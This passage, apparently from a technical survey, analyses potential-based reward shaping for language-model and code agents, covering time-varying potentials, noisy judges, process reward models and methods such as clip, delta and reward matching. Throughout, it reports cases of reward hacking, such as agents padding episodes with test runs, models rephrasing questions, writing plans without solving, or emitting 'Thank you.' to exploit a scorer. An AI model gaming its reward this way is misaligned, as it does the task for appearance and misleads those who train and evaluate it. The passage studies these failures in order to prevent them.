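where t is the time at which the agent arrived at s and t′ the time at which it arrived at s′. When the agent later leaves s′, the code subtracts the same Φ(s′, t′), even if the scorer would now give a different number. Each visit has a single value, which the code adds once and subtracts once, so the sum is still −Φ(s₀, t₀). This is why the random potentials in their maze slowed the agent down but did not change the route it finally learned. What does not survive is Wiewiora's equivalence with initial values, because values set before training cannot anticipate later changes in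 the potential.

Two papers seem to disagree about whether policy invariance holds when the potential changes over time. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) write that it "still holds". In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if developers update the potential along with the policy, and they recommend freezing the potential. Zhang and colleagues are right about the 1999 theorem, which assumes a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko rely on a later extension, which holds only if each visit to a state has a single potential value. In practice, whether invariance holds depends on when the potential is updated and which values the code uses.

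Suppose γ = 1 and the old scorer gives a state 0.6, while the new one gives it 0.2. If the update happens between episodes, each episode uses one scorer throughout and its potentials cancel. If the update happens while the agent is in that state, they still cancel as long as the code stored the 0.6 and subtracts it when the agent leaves. But if the code recomputes both potentials at each step with the latest scorer, the agent receives 0.6 on arrival and loses only 0.2 on leaving, so it keeps 0.4 because the score fell while it was there. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for this calculation, F_t = γΦ_t(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t), for a potential whose weights a language model reissues during training, and calls the result a violation of the guarantee.

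Updating the potential only between episodes isn't always enough. Many algorithms store old steps and learn from them repeatedly. The store may contain an old step into the state, with a shaping reward of +0.6, and a newer step out of it, with −0.2. Each came from an episode whose potentials cancelled, but an algorithm that learns values one step at a time combines them into a gain of 0.4 that no episode contained. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by recomputing every stored shaping reward whenever they retrain the potential. GRPO usually trains on fresh attempts, so this affects it less, but all attempts at one issue should use the same version of the scorer. Otherwise their starting potentials may differ, and the group comparison will treat that difference as a difference in performance.

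Even with consistent rewards, the agent's value estimates initially reflect the old potentials and may rank actions wrongly until further training corrects them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) requires consistent shaped rewards for the guarantee to carry over to algorithms that learn from their own value estimates. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation* attributes its training failure to this kind of moving objective and not to the size of the shaping rewards, which were only about 5% as large as the task's own. Müller and Kudenko also warn that frequent changes may hinder convergence. Freezing the scorer, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, is therefore sensible even where the extended theorem does not require it.

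### What the scorer and the agent can see

A code agent's state includes its whole history, so Φ can depend on whether the agent has reproduced the bug, which files it has read, or anything else it has done. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove this for agents whose context grows as they act. In their setting the outcome reward comes at the end of H steps, β is the discount factor, and the potential after the last step is zero. If h is the history before action t, then

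Q_shaped(h, a) = β^(H−t) Q_outcome(h, a) − Φ_t(h)

Neither β^(H−t) nor Φ_t(h) depends on the action, so the same actions are best with and without shaping. Φ can use information that the agent never sees, such as the results of the hidden tests, because the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum over an episode however they are computed.

A scorer with a short context window might read only the last 20,000 tokens of the history. Its score is less informative but still a function of the whole history, so the guarantee holds. The guarantee can fail if the same state gets different scores on arrival and on departure. For example, a developer might put the states before and after an action into one prompt, ask for a score for each, and cut the prompt to fit. A state may then get 0.6 as the "after" state in one prompt and 0.5 as the "before" state in the next, and the difference stays in the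 return.

A score that depends only on the latest output is riskier as a direct reward than as a potential. Wu and colleagues note that such a score can miss earlier evidence that changes the value of an action. For example, a test at step 10 may have ruled out a suspected function, but a scorer given only the output of step 59 might still reward the agent for editing that function at step 60. This could change which policy is optimal, which would not happen if the designer used the same scorer as a potential.

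The agent may also see a shortened history. This limits which policies it can follow, but shaping still preserves their ranking. Learning may become harder, however, because two histories that look the same to the agent can have different potentials, and a value network with the same limited view gives them the same value. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that the widely used algorithm PPO learns from individual rewards and sums over short stretches, not from the return of a whole episode. Potentials that cancel over the episode can therefore still add noise to its updates.

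### Noisy judges

A language model judge may score the same state 0.4 on one call and 0.7 on the next. This noise cancels if the code calls the judge once per visit and stores the score.

If the code calls the judge twice for each state, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, the noise doesn't cancel. Suppose the errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. They don't change the ranking of policies by expected return, but the 100 errors from 50 intermediate states add up to a standard deviation of 0.2 × √100 = 2, twice the reward for solving the issue. Storing and reusing each score removes this noise and halves the number of calls.

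Errors that do not average to zero are worse. Müller and Kudenko asked a vision-language model which of two images showed more progress on a robot task, and presented each pair in both orders. An unbiased model would pick the second image about half the time, but this one picked it in 81% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the task. A similarly biased judge for a code agent might score the "after" state 0.05 too high at every step. Over 100 steps the agent would collect 5 in unearned reward, as with the flat bonus for running tests.

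Müller and Kudenko's method avoids this problem because they use the comparisons to train a model that scores one image at a time, and use that model as the potential. In a door-opening task, they replaced the judge with artificial labels of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned the task, though they tended to do worse than unshaped agents at first. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the learned scores directly to the reward, the scores interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in their main comparison.

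### Scores that depend on the policy

A potential can depend on text the agent has written, because that text is part of the history. A fixed judge's rating of the agent's plan is therefore allowed. The theorem does not cover a score that depends on the agent's current weights, such as the probability the model assigns to a reference patch or its estimate of its own chance of success. Two policies can then have different potentials in the same state, including the starting state. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π without shaping, its shaped return is

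J′(π) = J(π) − Φ_π(s₀)

and the last term no longer shifts every policy equally. Suppose Φ_π is the agent's confidence that it will solve the issue. An agent that solves 60% of issues and starts with a confidence of 0.6 has a shaped return of 0. One that solves 40% and starts with a confidence of 0.1 has a shaped return of 0.3, so the worse agent ranks higher because it underrates itself. If the terminal potential isn't zero either, an agent can also gain by becoming more confident towards the end, whether or not its patch works.

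Policy-gradient methods avoid part of this problem if the code treats each score as a fixed number during an update, stores it once per visit and sets it to zero at the end. The shaped return from state s onward is then the original return minus Φ(s). This deduction is the same for every action in s, so the average update is the same as without shaping. But the shaped returns of different policies still aren't comparable, so a developer who saves several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest shaped return could end up with the one that solves 40%. At least one training run with a policy-dependent score has collapsed.

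*Length Value Model* proposes a cleaner way to use a learned prediction as a potential, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it in reinforcement learning. Their model predicts how much text a language model has yet to write, which depends on the policy. They propose to train the predictor first, freeze it, match its discount factor to the return's, and set the potential to zero at the end of the text. The frozen predictor will become less accurate as the policy changes, but each state's potential will stay the same.

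## Which learned step scores behave like potential differences

A trained network that scores states can serve as a potential, and policy invariance holds even if its scores are inaccurate. Invariance can fail when the network instead scores the action itself and the developer adds that score to the reward. No later term in the episode cancels the score, so its errors stay in the return.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a different reason for losing the guarantee. They write that exact potential-based shaping is rarely tractable in complex environments because the true potentials are unknown, so practical methods relax policy invariance. But the theorem doesn't require a true potential. Not knowing V* only makes it harder to find a potential that speeds up learning. Their method, which rewards a web agent for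 reaching milestones, raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on the WebArena-Lite web tasks from 6.4% to 43.0%, so training without the guarantee can still work well.

Even when the scores are accurate, rewarding each step with the score instead of the change in score can encourage useless steps. Suppose a network correctly estimates that an agent has a 90% chance of solving an issue from its current state. If the reward for each step is the estimate itself, an agent that idles there for 50 steps receives a total reward of 45. If the reward is the change in the estimate, the agent receives nothing for idling. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) saw a similar failure on mathematics problems. When they rewarded each step with a strong model's chance of finishing the solution from that point, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question. A strong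 model can solve a rephrased problem as well as the original, so every rephrasing scored highly.

The table classifies five common kinds of score by what happens when a developer adds them to the outcome reward with γ = 1.

| Score added at each step | Optimal policies if the scores are exact | Optimal policies if the scores contain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a learned state score, with a terminal potential of zero | Unchanged | Unchanged |
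| Correctness of the step | Can change | Can change |
| Advantage under a fixed reference policy | Unchanged | Unchanged if the accumulated bias is small enough |
| Log-ratio of two language models | Unchanged if training reached the optimum against the same reference model | Unchanged if the accumulated bias is small enough |
| Weighted sum of heuristics | Unchanged if every part is a potential difference; otherwise can change | Same as for exact scores |

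### A language model's progress score as a potential

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* applies the theorem to progress ratings. A language model splits the task into subgoals and, at each step, rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this rating times a constant c. The paper's Proposition 4.1 states that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the ratings are.

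To check this, the paper compares all four deterministic policies of a three-state task under four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward. The same policy is best under all four. However, the returns show that the terminal potential was not always zero. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return falls from 0.9 to 0.71, which equals 0.9 + 0.9² − 1. A terminal potential of zero would have made it −0.1.

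This oversight does no harm in the cases the paper tests, but it could in others. The agent in this task can either finish or keep moving between the first two states for a small penalty. If the final state had a potential of −2, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72, while moving back and forth forever would be worth about −0.47, so the agent would do best by never finishing. Both figures leave out the starting potential, which is the same for every policy.

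A second problem arises when the subgoal changes. The shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

where g is the subgoal the agent was pursuing when it acted. Suppose γ = 1 and c = 1, and the agent completes a subgoal, which raises its rating from 0 to 1. On the next step, the code subtracts the rating for the new subgoal, which may be 0. The agent therefore keeps the 1 it earned. If the plan for the SymPy issue is to reproduce the crash, find the function, edit it and run the tests, an agent can earn 4 by following the plan, whether or not the edit is correct. Solving the issue adds only 1.

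The designer can fix this by rating the new state against the new subgoal g′, so that F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). The potential then depends on the state and subgoal together, and the intermediate terms cancel. But completing a subgoal would now lower the potential, which discourages progress early in training. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the potential avoids this, as long as the total, including that count, still drops to zero at the end of the episode.

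The evidence for this approach is the theorem, not a training result. The paper's only training run used c = 0 because rating every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on a CPU would have taken weeks.

### Adding up correct steps

A PRM can also judge whether each step is correct. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K, a dataset of math solutions in which people marked each step. Suppose a developer built a similar PRM for code agents and gave a reward of 0.1 for each correct action. Opening the right file and rerunning the tests after an edit are both correct. As with the flat bonus for test runs, the agent gains by taking more of these steps than the task needs. It receives 9.9 for 99 of them, compared with 1 for solving the issue. More accurate labels wouldn't prevent this, because the extra steps are correct.

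The optimal policy stays the same in special cases, such as when every episode contains the same number of correct steps. Code agents choose how many steps to take, so that condition is unlikely to hold.

Some systems also add the outcome reward at every step. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), the reward for a step is the outcome plus the average of several independent PRM judgments of that step. An algorithm that summed these rewards over an episode would count the outcome 80 times for an 80-step fix and 10 times for a 10-step fix. Crediting each step only with its own reward would avoid this, but the shaping theorem does not cover that case.

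Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using summed PRM scores, and training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. The PRM gave high scores to steps in which the model planned its solution and low scores to mistakes in the solution, so the model learned to write plans without solving the problems.

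### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, called PURE, replaces the sum of future scores with their minimum. If step w has the lowest score in an attempt of n steps, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w

The method multiplies each step's score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, then adds up the results as usual. The return stays within the range of a single score however many steps the model takes, so the model can't raise its return by adding more good steps.

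Training with the minimum was much more stable. The model trained only on PRM scores averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on outcomes alone, and needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Combining PRM scores with outcomes on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Almost all of that last improvement came from one benchmark, AMC23. The averages use the best saved version of each model, so they don't show later collapses.

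The minimum doesn't preserve the optimal policy either. Suppose an agent opens the right file, breaks a test, repairs it and completes the fix, with scores of 0.8, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Its return from the first step is −0.5, and the repair and the final edit get no credit. An agent that takes two mediocre steps with scores of 0.2 and gives up has a higher return, 0.2. This problem matters more for code agents than for written proofs, because an agent often has to try something that fails before it finds the cause of a bug.

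Extra steps can lower the minimum step score but never raise it, so a policy gains nothing by padding an attempt but may gain by cutting it short. Cheng and colleagues found that with PRM scores alone, the model began around training step 270 to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. They attribute this to the PRM, which processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow. Using the minimum therefore delayed exploitation of the PRM but didn't prevent it.

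### Progress under a reference policy

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step score should measure progress instead of correctness. They choose a fixed reference policy μ, which they call the prover, and measure how much a step changes the prover's chance of finishing the task. This change is the step's advantage under μ, A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

Suppose the environment is deterministic, γ = 1 and the only task reward is the outcome. For every action except the last, Q^μ(s, a) equals V^μ(s′), the prover's chance of success from the next state. For the last action it equals the outcome. The values in the middle therefore cancel, and the scores of an episode add up to the outcome minus V^μ(s₀). Averaged over the episodes of a policy π, this gives

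E_π[ΣA^μ] = J(π) − J(μ)

where J is the expected return, here the success rate. This identity is the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, and it also holds in random environments.

The advantage is thus a potential difference plus a second copy of the outcome reward. If a developer adds it to the original reward with weight α, the expected return becomes

J(π) + α[J(π) − J(μ)] = (1 + α)J(π) − αJ(μ)

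The prover's success rate does not depend on π, so policies rank the same whether the prover is good or bad. With α = 1 and a prover that succeeds half the time, policies that solve 60% and 40% of issues have shaped returns of 0.7 and 0.3.

Setlur and colleagues train differently. They weight each step by

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

which includes the prover's advantage at the current step but not at later ones. If it included the later ones, the average weight would be (1 + α)Q^π(s, a) − αV^μ(s). The last term is the same for every action in a state, so the average update would be the same as with the outcome reward alone, apart from its size. Leaving out the later advantages gives the prover some influence over the average update, but it also takes the method outside the theorem.

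This can change which actions the agent learns to take. Suppose it can either patch the symptom of a bug or rewrite the function. After the patch, the best policy it can learn succeeds 70% of the time and the prover 60%. After the rewrite, the rates are 100% and 10%. With α = 1, the patch scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and the rewrite 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, before subtracting the same V^μ(s) from both. Training therefore favours the patch. Setlur and colleagues found that α = 5 worked best for their 2-billion-parameter model and α = 3 for their 9-billion-parameter one. At α = 5, a difference of just over 0.06 in the prover's success rate outweighs a difference of 0.3 in the agent's.

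The choice of prover therefore matters. If the prover is the agent itself, the weight again only changes the size of the outcome update. Scores are also near zero when the prover is so strong that it almost always succeeds, or so weak that it almost always fails, wherever it starts. Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound rises when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the agent's possible actions and falls when the prover and the agent rank those actions in conflicting ways. In their experiments, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the 9-billion-parameter agent. Training with these scores gave accuracy more than 7% higher than training on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The tasks were mathematics problems, where a wrong step doesn't alter any files, as it can for a code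 agent.

### How small errors add up

Now suppose a network predicts the advantage of each action, and a developer adds its predictions to the reward with weight α. Let E(π) be the average sum of the network's errors over an episode of policy π. The expected return is

(1 + α)J(π) − αJ(μ) + αE(π)

An optimal policy π* still does at least as well as every other policy π if

α[E(π) − E(π*)] ≤ (1 + α)[J(π*) − J(π)]

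for every π. The left side is the extra reward that π gets from errors, and the right side is what it loses by solving fewer issues. As with a noisy judge, the errors that matter are the systematic ones, because a policy can choose the actions that the network overrates.

Suppose the network scores every test run 0.02 too high. An agent that runs the tests 100 times gains 2.0 from this bias. With α = 1, always succeeding earns (1 + 1) × 1 = 2 more reward than always failing. The bias therefore cancels the benefit of solving the issue, and any larger bias makes the failing policy earn more.

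The table shows the largest bias per step at which the better policy still scores at least as high as the worse one, assuming the worse policy exploits the bias on all 100 steps and the better one never does.

| Weight α | Success rates of 100% and 0% | Success rates of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0024 |

A smaller weight gives more protection but makes the step scores a weaker guide to learning. The tolerances in the last column are very small for a learned model. Setlur and colleagues estimated each success rate for their training data from 20 continuations, so when the true rate is 50%, a single estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. Much of that noise averages out in training, but a network can still be consistently wrong about particular kinds of action.

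Predicting state values and subtracting them avoids this accumulation. Setlur and colleagues' network predicts a success rate for each partial solution, and they compute the advantage by subtracting successive predictions. If a developer added these differences over an episode, the errors in the middle would cancel, leaving only the errors in the first and last predictions. The first error is the same for all policies, and the developer can remove the last one by replacing the last prediction with the real test result. The errors do not cancel in Setlur and colleagues' own updates, because each step's weight includes only its own difference.

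### Improving on the previous policy

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses the agent's previous version as the reference. Its method, AgentPRM, trains a network to predict Q for that version. It then trains the next version to choose actions with high predicted values in states from recorded episodes, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous version. AgentPRM doesn't add these values up over an episode, so the agent can't gain by staying in a promising state.

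The performance-difference lemma gives a different guarantee. If the new policy picks actions whose average advantage under the old policy is never negative, the advantages add up to at least zero, so the new policy succeeds at least as often as the old one. Repeating this improvement is called policy iteration, and it can lead to an optimal policy when the values are exact and the agent can represent the improved policies.

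The guarantee weakens quickly with learned values. If each prediction is off by at most ε, the action with the highest predicted value may be worse than the old policy's average by up to 2ε. Over T steps, the success rate could fall by as much as 2εT. Choudhury's experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based household game with a limit of 30 steps, where errors of 0.01 would allow a fall of 0.6.

AgentPRM improved a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds. But when Choudhury trained the network on 10,000 episodes and continued to optimize against it, success fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted values kept rising. Training several networks on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their predictions rose. *RLVP* (2026) describes most learned step-level rewards as fragile in this way when an agent optimizes against them, and notes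 that reported gains depend heavily on how the training algorithm estimates advantages.

Choudhury also tried adding a reference policy μ with a success rate of 65%. The network's target became

(1 − α)Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

with α = 0.5. Choudhury calls this process reward shaping, but it can change the preferred action even if both terms are exact. In the earlier example, the patch gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 and the rewrite gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, again leaving out V^μ(s). The network also has to predict the combined target for each action, so its errors don't cancel as they would for a difference of state scores.

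Training was nevertheless more stable with the reference policy. Success rose steadily to 82%, whereas without the reference policy it fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because Choudhury estimated the reference policy's values from 70,000 episodes and the agent's own from 10,000. The improvement may come largely from the extra data.

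### Log-ratios of two language models

Some methods derive step scores from probabilities and need no step labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a language model on pairs of episodes, one better than the other. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better episode compared with the worse one, relative to a reference model. The score of an action is

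r(s, a) = β log [π_φ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

where π_φ is the trained PRM, π_old is a recent snapshot of the agent and β sets the scale. An action scores above zero if the PRM gives it a higher probability than the snapshot does. Zhang traces this idea to *From r to Q\** (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), which showed that DPO can be understood as learning action values.

Another version of Liu and colleagues' paper, titled *Online Process Reward Learning*, includes a theorem, numbered 3.3, that describes these scores as potential-based shaping. There is an ideal case in which this is nearly right. Suppose π_φ is the exact optimum of a task that pays the reward R and charges a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref. In a deterministic environment with γ = 1, it satisfies

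β log [π_φ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where V is the optimal value in the penalized task. Like the advantage, the score is a reward plus a potential difference. The scores of an episode add up to its total reward minus V(s₀). If R is the outcome reward, or a positive multiple of it, adding these scores preserves the ranking of policies.

This equation holds only if training reaches the global optimum, which a large network trained for a limited time generally won't. The preference data also have to determine the right R. If successful episodes are always preferred to failed ones, DPO can keep increasing the gap between them without limit, so the size of the scores depends on when training stops. R can also differ between two successful episodes, in which case the scores favour one kind of success over another.

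The reference model must also match the snapshot used in the score. If it doesn't, the score becomes

R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) + β log [π_ref(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

The last term penalizes actions that have become more likely since the reference snapshot was taken. If an action's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 and β = 0.05, the term is about −0.07. Over fifty such actions, the penalty would total about 3.5, more than three times the reward for solving an issue. Liu and colleagues update the snapshot during training and score actions at each training step with the PRM from the previous training step, so a mismatch is likely unless the code keeps the snapshot that matches that PRM.

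The version titled *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* makes a weaker theoretical claim. It shows that DPO fits a preference model in which an episode's reward is the sum of its step scores. This result allows many ways of dividing the reward among the steps, and it does not establish that the optimal policies for task success stay the same.

Even exact log-ratios would no longer be potential-based rewards when they reach the agent. Liu and colleagues normalize them separately from the outcomes, subtracting the mean of all step scores in a group of attempts and dividing by their standard deviation, then add the result, multiplied by a weight, to the outcome advantage. Because the normalized scores serve as training weights, subtracting the same mean for every action leaves the average update nearly unchanged. If they were rewards, the subtraction would add or remove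 a fixed amount per step and so favour longer or shorter episodes. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the scores the same spread whether they are informative or mostly noise. If every attempt in a group fails, the outcome advantages are all zero and the step scores alone determine the update.

Liu and colleagues report higher success rates than with outcome rewards alone. Averaged over three runs, success rose from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 86.3% to 91.7% on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In a separate comparison with one run per method, they also tried adding the step scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages. This gave 81.3% on WebShop, compared with 76.6% for outcome rewards alone and 89.1% for separate normalization. Separate normalization worked best but is further from the theorem's setting, though one run is weak evidence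 for the size of the difference.

### Weighted sums of heuristics

Developers often combine several signals into one reward. *SmartSearch* (2026), a paper on search agents, describes a reward that combines the scores for all steps and the final outcome, and adds a weighted reward for using the right format. A code agent's reward might include the share of tests that pass, a bonus for opening relevant files and a penalty for repeating commands.

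Potential differences remain potential differences when a developer weights and adds them. If F₁ comes from the potential Φ₁ and F₂ from Φ₂, then w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ comes from w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂. The composite is therefore safe if every part uses a potential that drops to zero at the end. Adding a flat bonus for each test run removes the guarantee for the whole sum. Training a network to predict the composite doesn't restore it, even if the predictions are perfect. (A developer can convert such a score into a safe reward afterwards, at some cost, or use it only to choose actions, as SWE-Shepherd does.)

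Limiting the total bonus gives weaker protection. If the parts of the reward that aren't potential-based always add up to between 0 and B, the policy that maximizes the new reward has a success rate at most B below the best possible. This is because a less successful policy can make up at most B through bonuses. For example, a bonus of 0.05 for each of the first two relevant files gives B = 0.1, so the success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. A penalty for every repeated command has no such limit unless the designer caps the total.

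Group normalization can give even a small bonus a large effect. Suppose ten attempts all fail, and the heuristic totals are 0.02 for five of them and 0.04 for the other five. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.03 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.01, which gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for failure and success when half the attempts pass. Potential-based parts wouldn't have this effect, because they add the same total to every attempt at the issue.

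## Converting an arbitrary step score so that it preserves the optimum

A designer who already has a PRM may not want to replace its ratings with a potential. Several methods instead adjust the ratings and are meant to preserve the optimal policies. Some turned out not to preserve them, and the ones that do discard much of the information in the ratings.

### Potentials that depend on the action

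Advice often concerns an action, not a state, such as "run the tests after an edit". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potential-based shaping to such advice in 2003. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the potential then depends on both the state and the action, and the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The potentials in the middle of the episode cancel as before. The one left over is Φ(s, a), so shaping lowers the value of each action by its own potential and not by one amount for the whole state. To recover the original optimal policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it compares actions.

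Suppose γ = 1 and the agent can choose between two edits, which lead to success 60% and 50% of the time. The designer recommends the first edit by giving it a potential of 0.3 and the second a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 0.3 and 0.5, so an agent that picks the edit with the higher shaped value chooses the worse edit. Adding the potentials back restores the original values of 0.6 and 0.5.

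A language model trained with GRPO has no table of action values to correct. If the developer instead adds Φ(s, a) to the action's shaped return, the result is exactly the original return, so the advice has no effect.

### Turning any reward into a potential

It can also be hard to express advice as a potential. If a recommended action has a potential of 1 in two consecutive states, the difference is zero and the agent gets no extra reward for following the recommendation. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method in which the designer specifies the extra reward directly and the algorithm finds the potential.

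Call the designer's reward R†. While the agent learns the task, a second value function, Φ, learns from the negative of R†. Once it has converged, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side, which has the form of a shaping reward, equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the term left over at the end of the calculation is the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). If so, the agent has nothing to add back when Φ starts at zero.

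In a test of the method on a 20 × 20 grid, the advice rewarded every move to the right or down, towards the goal. When this reward was added directly, the agent found a loop that collected it repeatedly, and its performance got worse over time. With the converted reward, the agent learned faster than it did without advice.

This argument has a problem. If the converted reward equals R† on average, the agent is training on R + R†, and bad advice can change which policy is optimal. Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. The leftover term at time t is the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), but the proof uses the initial potential, which is correct only for the first state and action of the run.

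They confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method did not converge to the optimal route, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative during training. The correction uses the latest value of Φ, while the agent's past rewards were based on earlier, less negative values. The correction therefore outweighs those rewards and discourages the recommended actions.

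Their repair, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task and Φ from the negated advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, so the agent can converge to the original optimum. In the larger grid and in a pole-balancing task, good advice sped up learning. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice. In the small grid, the best values were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Developers can't choose C this way in advance if they don't know how reliable their PRM is.

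Fading out the scores also fails if the agent still needs them. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents need an exploration bonus. They reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Performance was good at first, fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered.

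### Clip and delta

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a failure of raw PRM scores. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the PRM's score for each step, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the data. The model had learned to write many short steps, some just a single word or emoji, because most steps earned a positive score.

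They proposed two remedies. **Clip** subtracts a threshold η from each score r and caps the result at zero:

r_clip = min(r − η, 0)

A good step now earns nothing, so repeating it doesn't pay. **Delta** subtracts the score of the next step:

r_delta(k) = r_k − r_(k+1)

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets no step score. From any step k before the last, the remaining rewards add up to αr_k plus the outcome reward, where α is the weight on the step scores, so adding later steps doesn't raise this total.

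The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes both methods as protection against repetition and excessive length, but neither preserves the optimal policy. Clip penalizes exploration. Suppose η is 0.8 and a code agent needs 17 exploratory actions, each with a score of 0.5, to find a bug. The penalties of 0.3 per action add up to 5.1. In Gao and colleagues' experiments a correct answer was worth 5, so with the same weights the agent would earn more reward by giving up at once.

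Delta has the same flaw as using an action-dependent potential without adding it back. If we set Φ(s, a) to minus the step's weighted score, the delta reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) with γ = 1. The term left over is the step's own weighted score, which depends on the action. With Gao and colleagues' weights, a first step that scores 0.9 and leads to success half the time is worth 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.4, while one that scores 0.2 and leads to success 60% of the time is worth 3.2, so Delta favors the step that is less likely to succeed. Subtracting the previous step's score instead of the next one's would have given ordinary potential-based shaping, provided that the final potential was zero.

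In training, both methods prevented the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3% with clip, 30.7% with delta and 31.4% with the two combined, compared with 30.6% for the outcome reward alone. Across six models, the combination beat the outcome reward on MATH in five cases, each time by less than one percentage point. (These figures are for the model's most likely answer. The gains were somewhat larger when it sampled answers at random.)

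### Paying a score now and deducting it later

If the agent receives each step score when it acts and loses the same amount later, the scores can't change its total. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, call this generalized reward matching. The adjusted score is

F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) m_(t,i) F_i

where the sum runs over the steps i up to and including t, and m_(t,i) is the share of step i's score that the algorithm deducts at step t. The shares for each score must add up to 1, and no deduction may come before the score it cancels. The score itself may depend on the whole history but not on future actions. Under these conditions the optimal policies stay the same. They also proved that matching covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimum.

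The simplest version makes all the deductions at the last step. With γ = 1, this is potential-based shaping in which Φ is the sum of the scores so far and drops to zero at the end. Even the flat bonus for running tests then preserves the optimum.

Forbes and colleagues tested matching in a grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and receives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares. In the setting with the largest bonus, trained agents with the unadjusted bonus took 62 steps per episode because they kept exploring instead of going to the goal. Agents took 38 steps when a matching deduction followed each bonus ten steps later. Agents without a bonus almost never reached the goal. The matched bonus added nothing to the total reward, but it helped because it affected the agents' behaviour before they had learned to expect the deduction.

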